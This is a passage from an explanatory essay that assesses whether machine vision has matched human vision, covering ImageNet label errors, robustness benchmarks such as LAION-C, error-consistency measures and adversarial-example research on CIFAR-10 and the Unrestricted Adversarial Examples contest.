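The panel reconsidered only the machines' mistakes, but the 2020 team had already reviewed every answer the people gave, so the machines were getting a review that the people had already had. The overall lead is 14 mistakes against 26, or about two standard errors, so it is probably real. The person's lead on objects is about one picture, which is too small to be meaningful.

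### The ceiling that wrong labels set

All these comparisons depend on the image labels, and ImageNet's original labels are poor. Its makers searched the internet for pictures of a category and asked people whether each picture showed it, without offering alternatives. Somebody shown a school bus and asked whether it is a "passenger car" may well say yes.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, made new labels for the validation images by showing raters several candidate labels at once. The candidates came from the original labels and from six models, and five raters judged each of the 24,889 images on which the models had not all agreed with the original label. Against the new labels, the original labels scored 90.02 per cent. Two image classifiers scored 90.54 and 90.55 per cent, so they were slightly better than the original labels at predicting what people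 would say was in a picture.

In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about 0.3 per cent of ImageNet's labels were wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures from scratch. The paper puts the error rate at about 12 per cent. A third of the pictures show things from more than one category, and 3.8 per cent show nothing from any of ImageNet's categories.

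After leaving out the pictures that show nothing from the list, 48,114 remain, and the old label is right for 91.4 per cent of them. A viewer who only names things that are in the picture can therefore score at most 91.4 per cent against the old labels. In practice they would score lower, because when a picture shows several things, they would have to guess which one the old label names.

EVA-02, the best of the ten systems that Volkov and colleagues tested, matches 91.3 per cent of the old labels, but some of those matches are to labels that are wrong. On the 43,964 pictures where the old label is right, EVA-02 gives an acceptable answer about 42,570 times, yet it matches the old label about 43,940 times across all the pictures. The other 1,370 or so matches must come from the 4,150 pictures where the old label is wrong, so EVA-02 repeated the mistake on at least a third of them. The likely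 reason is that the training pictures were labeled in the same way as the test pictures, and a network can learn the labelers' habits along with the objects. Beyer and colleagues had found signs of this in pictures of desktop computers, which usually appear next to a monitor and a keyboard. Choosing at random among the correct labels would match the old label on about 30 per cent of these pictures, but one leading system matched it on 71 per cent.

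Near the ceiling, a model may gain another half a point by recognizing objects better or by imitating the labelers better, and the score doesn't show which. The pictures that models still miss don't help much either. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, collected the 1,892 validation pictures that every classifier in a set of 66 got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61 per cent had a wrong label. Only 11 per cent were correctly labeled pictures of one kind of object that no model could name.

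The new labels have problems too. Guo found that the two relabelings agree on whether the old label was right for only 86 per cent of pictures. In an earlier study, Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators difficult pictures on which the language model GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and the annotators accepted the model's answer in about half of the cases. A figure like 12 per cent is therefore only approximate, but even half of it would be many times larger than the 0.16-point margin of 2015.

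Today's general-purpose multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images, do worse on ImageNet than the specialized classifiers. In the comparison by Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, scored 72.5 per cent on the old labels and 77.6 on the new ones, while EVA-02 scored about 91 on both. The language models gain more from the correction, presumably because they never learned the patterns in the old labels. The gap between the two kinds of model matters for forecasts that require one system to do everything, because the systems that can read, count and describe a scene don't hold the record scores on ImageNet. The study tested only machines, so it doesn't show how a trained person would compare with either kind on the new labels.

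### Auditing a claimed crossing

ImageNet's human baseline was unusually well documented for its time, and it still came down to one person. The problem is general. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of superhuman performance. They offer a long reporting checklist for researchers who run such studies. Somebody judging a forecast usually has only the published scores, and can get most of the way with a shorter one:

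- Who were the people, how many were there, and how much did they practice?
- Did both sides get the same items, the same number of guesses and comparable tools?
- Is the gap clearly larger than its standard error, and would it survive a change of person?
- Is the gap larger than the share of wrong labels, and did somebody check the mistakes of both sides with equal care?
- Did one system get the score, or a combination, or the best of many attempts?
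- Which kinds of item does each side fail on?

The 2015 claim does badly on nearly all of these. The 2022 comparison does much better, although its human score also comes from one person, chosen as the best of five.

On the average reading, the ImageNet results are fairly clear for one task, sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Machines passed untrained people at it in about 2012, and by 2022 they had matched or passed a very well-trained person. That is well within the time Zuckerberg allowed, though naming objects is only part of what he was talking about.

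The worst-condition reading requires scores from several conditions, and ImageNet provides two if animals and objects count separately. In 2022, the machine's lower score of the two was 98.4 per cent and the person's was 95.4, so the machine passes. It also comes within one picture of passing the stricter version, which requires it to match people in every condition. Testing most of the conditions people worry about, such as bad light or unfamiliar settings, requires other image collections.

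The no-easy-failure reading applies to tasks, and on the task of naming objects the machine's 98.8 per cent is safely above a threshold of 95. The Google model's 155 major mistakes look silly, but they amount to less than one picture in a hundred. They would count against the model if they were concentrated in one easy kind of picture, but Vasudevan and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the categories it confused. ImageNet doesn't test counting, reading for its own sake or judging distance, so a machine could fail at any of these without lowering its score.

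Testing the job reading requires knowing how serious each mistake is, but ImageNet scoring counts all mistakes equally, including those on the dough and the kuvasz. The scores provide no evidence about the adversarial reading, because nobody chose or altered the pictures to fool a machine.

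## Checking performance on unfamiliar and distorted images

By 2022, a machine had matched or passed a very well-trained person at sorting ImageNet photographs. But people can also recognize a chair in fog, in a pencil sketch or upside down on a lawn, and the worst-condition reading depends on whether machines can match them on such images. A fair test needs two sets of images from the same categories, one similar to the machine's training images and one that differs from them in a known way. People and machines have to label both sets, since the changed images may be harder for people too.

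### Early networks and unfamiliar noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three well-known networks on twelve kinds of distortion, such as blur, low contrast, rotation and random noise. They grouped ImageNet's categories into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, car and chair, so that participants didn't need to know dog breeds. Because the networks process a picture in a single pass, the researchers showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and then replaced it with a patch of noise, to leave their brains little time for a second pass. They collected 82,880 answers, mostly from five or six people per experiment.

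People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-color pictures. People did better on the other ten distortions, narrowly on three and by a larger margin on seven. When the noise was strong, one network labeled almost every picture a bottle.

The team then trained new networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one kind of distortion did far better than people on that kind, but the training hardly helped with other kinds. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise makes every pixel slightly lighter or darker. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on the first did no better than guessing on the second. The team also trained two networks on every distortion except one kind of noise, and they got only 11 to 14 per cent right on the missing kind. Guessing would get 6.25 per cent, and a network trained on that noise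 got over 70.

A judge in 2018 could therefore have found both a superhuman score and a very poor one on nearly the same task, depending on whether the network had seen the distortion in training. The judge has to check what a system was trained on before counting its score as evidence of robustness.

### Natural shifts and effective robustness

Models can also lose accuracy on new images that nobody has distorted. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set, ImageNet-V2, built by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as possible. Every model tested was less accurate on the new set, though the ranking of the models barely changed. Each additional point of accuracy on the old set went with more than one additional point on the new set, so better models lost less. Trained labelers in the study by Shankar and colleagues did about as well on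 the new set as on the old, which suggests that the new images weren't much harder for people.

Models also score lower on ObjectNet, another collection of unaltered photographs, which shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 categories with ImageNet. Some of its labels are doubtful, but *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites a check that found a substantial drop even after allowing for those labels.

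Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. A model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures predicted its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, and on ObjectNet nearly as well. A model that does better on shifted pictures may therefore just be a better model all round. To separate the two, they define effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected from the standard accuracy alone. The researchers estimated β by converting the accuracies of 78 models with ordinary training to log odds and fitting a line to them.

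In their example, model A scores 80 per cent on the standard test and 75 on the shifted one, while model B scores 90 and 76. If ordinary models that score 80 on the standard test score 68 on the shifted one, and those that score 90 score 80, then A has an effective robustness of +7 points (75 − 68) and B has −4 (76 − 80). B still gets slightly more of the shifted pictures right.

Few methods raised effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on more varied data helped most consistently, but not by much. A network that learned 11,000 categories instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points, while one that learned from 300 million pictures lost 0.2. Some networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes had high effective robustness on neighboring video frames, but they still did worse on those frames than ordinary networks because they were much less accurate overall. Resistance to computer-made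 distortions was at best a weak guide to resistance to natural shifts, so a judge can't rely on tests with such distortions to predict how a system will perform in new places or with new cameras.

Effective robustness compares a model with other models, but the forecast is about how it compares with people. If people score 76 on the shifted pictures, B has matched them and A hasn't, whatever the two models' effective robustness. A judge therefore needs the robustness gap between machine and people to reach a verdict. Effective robustness is more useful to a forecaster predicting whether the next gain on the benchmark will carry over to other pictures.

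### Larger training sets

Three years after the first comparison, the Tübingen laboratory ran a bigger one, reported in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). It tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and twelve graded distortions, and recorded 85,120 human answers. The best models now matched or beat people on most of the sets. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. The stronger models had learned from between 14 million and 940 million pictures, compared with about 1.2 million in ImageNet. ViT-22B, a very large Google network released later, gets 80 per cent right on the same benchmark, while the average person gets 72, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

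This evidence has two weaknesses. First, people again saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, which suits a study of how the brain works but underestimates how well people see when they have more time. Second, web-sized training sets may have already included these distortions, which would make the models' success more like that of the 2018 networks trained on the same noise they were tested on.

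### LAION-C

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix the second problem. The usual test of distorted images had been ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019. It adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital faults such as heavy compression to ImageNet photographs. These distortions were new to networks trained only on clean ImageNet pictures. But many current models were trained on collections like LAION, which contains hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, including many that are blurred, foggy or badly compressed. Li and colleagues easily found LAION pictures that resembled each type of distortion in ImageNet-C.

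They replaced these with six distortions too artificial to be common online. On a standard measure of how much two image collections differ, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40. Models also score much lower on LAION-C, which the researchers count as further evidence that it is unfamiliar. This evidence is weaker, because a distortion can be hard without being new, and people found these hard too.

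The pictures come from 16 broad categories, with 273 per category. Each appears with all six distortions at five strengths, which makes about 131,000 images. The researchers tested 58 vision models, and also tested the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. Nineteen university students gave 11,400 answers in a dark, quiet booth. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, over ten times as long as in the earlier studies, and had two more seconds to choose a category. They first practiced on other distortions and could earn small bonuses.

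The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths:

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (other pictures of similar color replace the tiles) | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines (short bent strokes replace the image) | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Glitched (strips and color channels slide sideways) | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
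| Luminance checkerboard (squares turn lighter or darker) | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes (circles, squares and stars cover the image) | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 54.2 |
| Stickers (small patches of other pictures cover the image) | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 54.1 |

EVA-02, a specialized classifier from the same family as the one that led the relabeled ImageNet test, beat the average person on all six distortions. EVA-G, a larger related model, had the highest average, 67.5 per cent, but did slightly worse than the average person on mosaics and glitched pictures.

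The "best person" column gives the highest human score on each distortion, so it combines results from several people. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so about six students saw each one. By the n/(n + 1) rule, the best of six people stands at about the 86th percentile. EVA-02 trails this composite by half a point on glitched pictures and by 4.4 points on mosaics. Even the mosaic gap is uncertain, because each student labeled only 300 pictures per distortion, which gives each score a standard error of nearly three points, and choosing the highest of six scores biases the human result upward.

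The leading models did not need special training on the new distortions. Li and colleagues gave such training to one network, ViT-H, to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to solve the task. Training on over 336,000 of them raised its average score from 57 to 88 per cent. The higher score doesn't measure robustness, because the distortions were no longer new to the network, and the comparison with people doesn't rely on it.

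EVA-02's 12-point lead over the best people still needs qualifying, because most of it comes from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. On the other three distortions, EVA-02 averages 63.3 per cent and the best people 64.0. At full strength, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90 per cent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models identify the object partly from the background. Guessing "boat" from a strip of water is a real skill that people use too, but it fails when the object is somewhere unusual, as it did for the classifiers that learned to associate waterbirds with water.

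The average also depends on how strong the researchers made each distortion. They set the top level so that either people or one ordinary network could only guess. A different choice would have changed the size of the lead. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a case where the choice of pictures had a large effect. In the original experiment, researchers cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognize the object. People's accuracy fell by 71 percentage points at the last crop and the machines' by only 14, which looked like a deep difference. When a machine chose the crops instead, its accuracy fell more than people's did.

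The results for each distortion are less sensitive to this than the overall average, and they are enough to judge some readings of the forecast. EVA-02 passes the average and worst-condition readings when compared with the average student, and it also meets the stricter condition of matching people on every distortion. GPT-4o, which is more relevant if one system has to do everything, passes the first two readings but fails the stricter one because it does worse than the average student on mosaics and glitched pictures. These conclusions apply only to naming objects under these six distortions, and a machine might still fail on another.

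### Why "not robust" needs a date

In 2018, machines could recognize objects in clean photographs but not under unfamiliar distortions. By 2025, the best classifiers could also recognize objects under six distortions designed to be unfamiliar to them. Robustness gaps can close, just as benchmark gaps can. Someone who rejects Zuckerberg's 2016 forecast because of the 2018 experiments is using evidence from the second or third year of a ten-year window. The claim that machines are not robust needs a date, a named set of systems and a list of conditions, for the same reasons that the forecast did.

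These tests also go out of date. ImageNet-C's images were unfamiliar to networks trained only on ImageNet, but not to later networks trained on images from the web. LAION-C could also go out of date, because its images are public. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on them, but anyone judging a future model that scores 95 per cent will have to check whether its developers complied.

Evidence from 2026 on more natural changes to images is mixed and harder to compare with human performance. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (August 2026) reports how well eight multimodal models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, described scientific figures. Rotating a figure lowered the quality score by 19.4 points on average, because the models left things out and misread labels. Low contrast lowered it by 4 to 7 points, while noise, which defeated the networks of 2018, had almost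 no effect. Placing the figure inside its original page, where readers usually see it, lowered most models' scores by 2 to 5 points. Sideways labels slow people down too, though a person can tilt the page. Without human descriptions of the same figures, a judge can't tell how much of the 19.4-point drop reflects a gap between models and people.

In November 2026, *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compared an ordinary network with one that has quarter-turn rotations built into its design. When the test switched to a second collection of dog photographs, taken in a different country with different cameras, the rotation network was 15.3 points more accurate. Its lead was 2.3 points on tissue slides from hospitals not used in training and 1.5 points on photographs of scenes. The large gap on dog photographs means that ordinary networks of that size clearly still lose accuracy when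 the camera and place change. However, these networks are much smaller than the leading systems, so the result is weak evidence about what the best systems could do in 2026.

### Must a machine fail on the same pictures?

A machine and a person can have the same accuracy while making quite different mistakes. Some researchers would say that such a machine has not matched human vision. They measure the overlap with error consistency, a version of a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

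κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are their accuracies.

Suppose two observers each get 90 of 100 pictures right. They are both right on 84 and both wrong on 4, so they agree on 88. On the other 12, each observer is wrong on 6 that the other gets right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent, so κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Most of the 88 per cent agreement comes from both observers usually being right. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

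Wolff and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.43 between two people and 0.26 between ViT-22B and a person on the 17 sets from 2021. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that even quite different models tended to fail on the same pictures. For a buyer, this means a second model may not catch the first one's mistakes, while a person might catch them.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, a study from March, compared errors at matched levels of difficulty. A given amount of blur and a given loss of contrast have no common unit, so they measured each distortion by how much it hurts people:

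Δ = (mean log odds on distorted pictures − mean log odds on clean ones) / s

The log odds of an accuracy a are ln(a / (1 − a)), and s is the standard deviation of the log odds on clean pictures. For those pictures, the mean log odds were 2.14, or about 89 per cent correct, and s was 0.28. If a distortion brings everyone down to 50 per cent, the log odds are 0 and Δ = (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6. Any other distortion with the same Δ is equally hard for people, however different it looks.

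The scores fell into four groups, from pictures that people find about as easy as clean ones to pictures on which they can only guess. Xu and colleagues left out the last group because people's errors there are random and no machine could share them. In the two middle groups, they compared 31 models with people on error consistency and on how often both gave the same wrong answer. People agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. The ranking of the models also depended on difficulty, which an average over all distortion strengths would have hidden. On moderately hard pictures, the errors of older convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers, but on very hard pictures they were less so.

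Those 31 models did not include the leading commercial systems. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (August 2026) tested 45 models, 23 of them commercial, on 80 black silhouettes of objects such as airplanes and cats. For comparison, they reused the answers of ten people from an earlier laboratory study, who had averaged 71.9 per cent correct. Thirty-four models were more accurate, and four of those also reached 0.489, the average kappa between two people on these pictures: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4-Pro (0.493).

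So the human ceiling in the March study is not a ceiling for every model and task. With only 80 pictures, the estimates are rough, and scores for pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Model errors also have not become steadily more human-like, since two later versions of Claude Opus scored 0.329 and 0.389.

The best argument for requiring similar errors is about trust. Xu and colleagues argue that people can more easily predict and accept a machine's mistakes if they would have made the same ones. Drivers slow down in fog because they expect trouble, but they have no reason to slow down for shadows that only the machine misreads. "Match" can also mean "resemble", which is the sense a scientist needs when modeling the human visual system.

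But error consistency gives strange results as a test of capability. A model that never made a mistake would have a kappa of exactly 0 with any person who made some. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures given to one model, its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.37, but its accuracy fell from 78 per cent to 72. The blur imitates what the eye passes on in a brief glimpse, so it may well make the system a better model of people, but it did not make it better at recognising the pictures.

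A low kappa between those extremes needn't be a bad sign. Suppose a person gets 80 pictures out of 100 right and a machine gets 95, including all of the person's 80. They agree on 85 pictures and p_e is 0.77, so kappa is about 0.35. That is below the human average of 0.43, although the machine never fails where the person succeeds. Another machine with 80 per cent accuracy could have the same kappa and fail on about ten pictures that the person got right. Kappa doesn't distinguish the two machines, though they differ in what people worry about when they say that machines make silly mistakes.

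Equal accuracy is therefore the better standard for "match human vision" in a capability forecast, unless the forecaster was talking about how vision works. For a forecast of "better than people", the wording in Zuckerberg's 2016 remark, it makes no sense to require that the machine share people's failures. A judge who is concerned about silly mistakes can take the pictures that nearly everyone gets right and count how many the machine gets wrong. Geirhos and colleagues published people's answers to the individual pictures in their 2021 test, so anyone with access to a model can make that count.

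## Checking performance against deliberately misleading images

LAION-C tests every system on the same six distortions, whereas the adversarial reading lets an adversary study one system and pick whichever permitted change makes it fail.

### What robust accuracy measures

The most studied test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph consists of 3,072 color values, and the adversary may raise or lower every value by up to 8 on a scale of 255, about 3 per cent. People often can't see the difference. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test pictures for which no permitted change produces a wrong answer.

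Testers can't try every permitted change to a picture, so they run a standard set of strong attacks and count the pictures the network still classifies correctly. The score is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, one network from 2021 scored 71.28 per cent under the standard attacks, but a further attack lowered its score to 64.20. Four published defenses score below 2 per cent. A new record for robustness is therefore more open to revision than a new record on ordinary pictures.

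These RobustBench entries show how the best score has moved:

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). A month later, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, none published after 2024. Either the problem has become very hard or researchers have stopped submitting, and we can't tell which from the leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66 per cent.

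The best ordinary networks name nearly all the unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the most robust one misses about 6 per cent. This difference matters if the forecast requires a single system to have both the best ordinary score and the best resistance to attack. Multimodal models are also vulnerable to attack. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) found that models without special training score near zero on adversarial images. Randomly transforming each picture before the model processes it raised their scores to about the level of models trained to resist attacks, at least against an adversary who can't inspect the system.

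Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why the problem persists. They collected images that a network labeled "cat" with more than 90 per cent confidence and measured in how many directions those images vary:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction, so variation spread evenly over k directions gives d = k. Real photographs of one class had a d of about 10. The set of images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to a class had a d of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to every picture, so a small change to a photograph of a dog can produce an image the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with a lower d were more robust.

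The comparison probably exaggerates how much the network differs from people. It compares everything the network accepts as a cat with photographs of cats, but people also recognize cats in drawings, heavy noise and false color. Researchers can sample as many of the images a network accepts as cats as they like, but they have no similar way to sample the images a person would accept.

### The forecast that came in too high

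In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Forecasters recruited through the prediction site Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score at the end of June in each of the next four years.

Forecasters predicted a robust accuracy of 70.4 per cent for June 2022, but the result was 66.6. This was the only one of the four benchmarks where the result fell below the forecast. The competition mathematics score was 50.3 per cent, against a prediction of 12.7, and the scores for exam knowledge and video recognition also beat their forecasts. Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety progressed slowly.

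One year of one benchmark is weak evidence for that. The forecasters had expected a gain of almost four points by June 2022, but the record still dated from March 2021, before the contest opened. Records of this kind rise in jumps, though. The leaderboard lists a score of 70.69 per cent from a 2023 conference paper, so the prediction came true about a year late. By the contest's last date, June 2025, the record was 73.71 per cent. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the second year's forecasts only for mathematics and exam knowledge.

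The choice of column also affects the 2022 result. The network that fell from 71.28 to 64.20 came from a 2021 conference, and it would have put the answer slightly above the forecast if the question had counted only scores under the standard attacks. The reported 66.6 matches the column for the lowest score anybody has found. A forecasting question needs to specify which attacks count, even when it includes a number, a date and a public table.

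### How people do on the same pictures

The 73.71 per cent record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know how far larger networks and more data could raise it. They trained networks of many sizes on artificial CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted a formula to the results. With training pictures of perfect quality it reduces to:

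L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, a measure of error, N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of training pictures. The other symbols are constants estimated from the training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. Bartoldson and colleagues convert that remaining loss to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent, so on this estimate no amount of scaling would reach 100 per cent.

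Getting near the ceiling would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The record network took a little over 10²¹. The estimate extrapolates across almost nine powers of ten, so it could easily be wrong. It also covers only one family of networks trained in one way, so it is better evidence that the 2024 method won't reach the human level than that no method will.

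To find out what causes the ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 altered pictures, out of 10,000, that the team's best network had got wrong. The three people were right on about 64 per cent on average. If they would also have been right on all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

Some of the pictures no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 as invalid because fewer than two of the four viewers had named the original class and none had done so with high confidence. In 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the viewers gave the same wrong answer. An alteration of 3 per cent can evidently turn a blurry picture of a horse into a fairly convincing picture of something else, at least at 32 pixels square.

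Dropping the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49 per cent and people's to 96.46 per cent. The gap stays at about 17 points. So the invalid pictures explain why nobody can score 100 per cent, but not why the network does worse than people.

Those 17 points don't measure the gap relevant to the adversarial reading, because the adversary chose each alteration to fool the network and nobody searched for alterations that would fool these three people. According to a footnote in the study, both scores are upper bounds, since stronger attacks on the network may exist and nobody attacked the humans, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

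GPT-4 is a fairer comparison with people, since the adversary targeted neither. It got 44 per cent of the 2,629 pictures right, about 20 points less than the people. But the study gives no GPT-4 score for the unaltered versions, so the model may just have had trouble with tiny pictures. GPT-4 is also old. It would be inexpensive to repeat the test with a current model and both versions of each picture, and a judge would learn more from the results than from another leaderboard entry.

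### Looking for attacks on people

An adversary can read every number inside a neural network and calculate which changes to an image will most degrade its performance. Nobody can do this with a brain, so people may look robust partly because nobody has been able to attack them as effectively.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether pictures altered to mislead ten networks at once would also fool people. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

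The experiment had two controls. In one, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it, which degrades the picture just as much but should not push viewers towards the wrong animal. In the other, people had to choose between two answers that were both wrong, such as "dog" or "cat" for an airplane altered to look like a dog to the networks. If they chose "dog" more often than chance, the alteration was steering their answers, not just making the picture harder to see.

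The altered pictures did influence people's answers when they saw them only briefly. However, the researchers allowed changes of 32 steps on the color scale, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit and large enough to notice, and they judged that a person with unlimited time would still name the original animal. The result therefore does not provide a human robust accuracy to compare with the machine's. Bartoldson and colleagues add that pictures made to fool robust networks can mislead people even when they have extra time, so the human score may fall as the networks under attack improve.

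Elsayed and colleagues also point out that if the right answer for an altered picture is whatever people say it shows, people's robust accuracy is automatically 100 per cent. To avoid this, they keep the label that people gave the original picture, as Bartoldson and colleagues do. That makes human error possible, but it counts people as wrong when the alteration really has changed what the picture shows. A judge has to know which rule a study used before comparing its human and machine scores.

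In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, the psychologists Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can tell what a machine will mistake a picture for. They showed 200 participants 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labeled as objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, participants chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set. They picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, and 98 per cent of participants did better than chance. When people chose among all 48 labels, about nine in ten still beat chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to a machine's mistakes.

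The number of people who beat chance is a poor measure of how often they agreed with the network. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, eLife, 2020) reanalyzed the data. With 48 labels, a person needed only two matches in 48 pictures to count as agreeing, and half of those with exactly one match counted too. Someone choosing at random gets two or more matches about 26 per cent of the time and exactly one about 37 per cent of the time, so about 45 per cent of people choosing at random (26 + 37/2) would have counted as agreeing. The average person matched the network on about 10 per cent of the pictures, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance. None of the 335 people matched it on half of them.

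Dujmović and colleagues then changed the wrong answers that people could choose from. One pattern, which the network called a volcano, contains a fluorescent orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the alternatives are random, so the new experiment used lighter, missile and table lamp, which can also have a glowing orange curve. Across ten such patterns, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8 per cent with random alternatives to 28.5 per cent with similar ones, where chance is 25 per cent. In another experiment, agreement fell below chance when they swapped in different patterns that the network had given the same labels.

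These two studies test whether people and machines see alike, so they are relevant if "match" means "resemble". They don't measure whether people can be misled, so they can't raise or lower the human baseline under the adversarial reading. The reanalysis does give us less reason to assume that a human supervisor would know which mistakes to expect.

### Bird or bicycle

Limiting changes to 3 per cent makes robustness easy to measure, but real opponents can ignore the limit. They can rotate a picture, photograph an object from an odd angle, or search for an ordinary photo that the system gets wrong. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that allows all of this. The contest's rules are a good model for defining "robust vision" so that a judge can decide whether a system has achieved it.

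A defender submits a program that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its full code and may submit any picture. A picture counts only if all the human judges agree that it is obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle. If the program confidently gives the other answer, it loses. The first program to survive 90 days wins half the prize money. To stop a program from winning by always abstaining, the rules require it to answer correctly on at least 80 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures.

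Nobody has to define how large a change may be or what "human-level" means. The unanimity rule removes every picture that might confuse people, so it also solves the problem of invalid pictures. The question would nearly pass the clairvoyance test, but somebody would still have to choose the human judges and decide appeals.

Winning would not quite show that a program satisfies the adversarial reading, however. A program is allowed to abstain on every picture an attacker sends, while the people who label those pictures have to recognize all of them. But a program loses if it makes a single confident error in 90 days, which is stricter than the reading requires. Survival also depends on how hard attackers try, and they may not try hard for a small prize. A defeat would therefore be more informative than a win. A program that can't reliably tell a bird from a bicycle has not matched people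 at seeing, but one that can might still fail to recognize many other things that people do.

Google announced the contest in September 2018. According to *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), a warm-up with fixed attacks would come first, and the full contest, with prizes, would follow once somebody had clearly beaten those attacks. In the warm-up, an ordinary network scored 100 per cent on clean pictures but only 1.6 per cent under one of the attacks. In December 2019, two researchers submitted a program that scored 100 per cent on everything.

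The full contest does not appear to have opened. In November 2025, almost six years after that entry arrived, the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, still described the organizers as verifying it and "preparing to launch", and the warm-up as under way. Besides good rules, the contest needed people to run it, pay the judges and fund the prizes.

### Forecasting a solution

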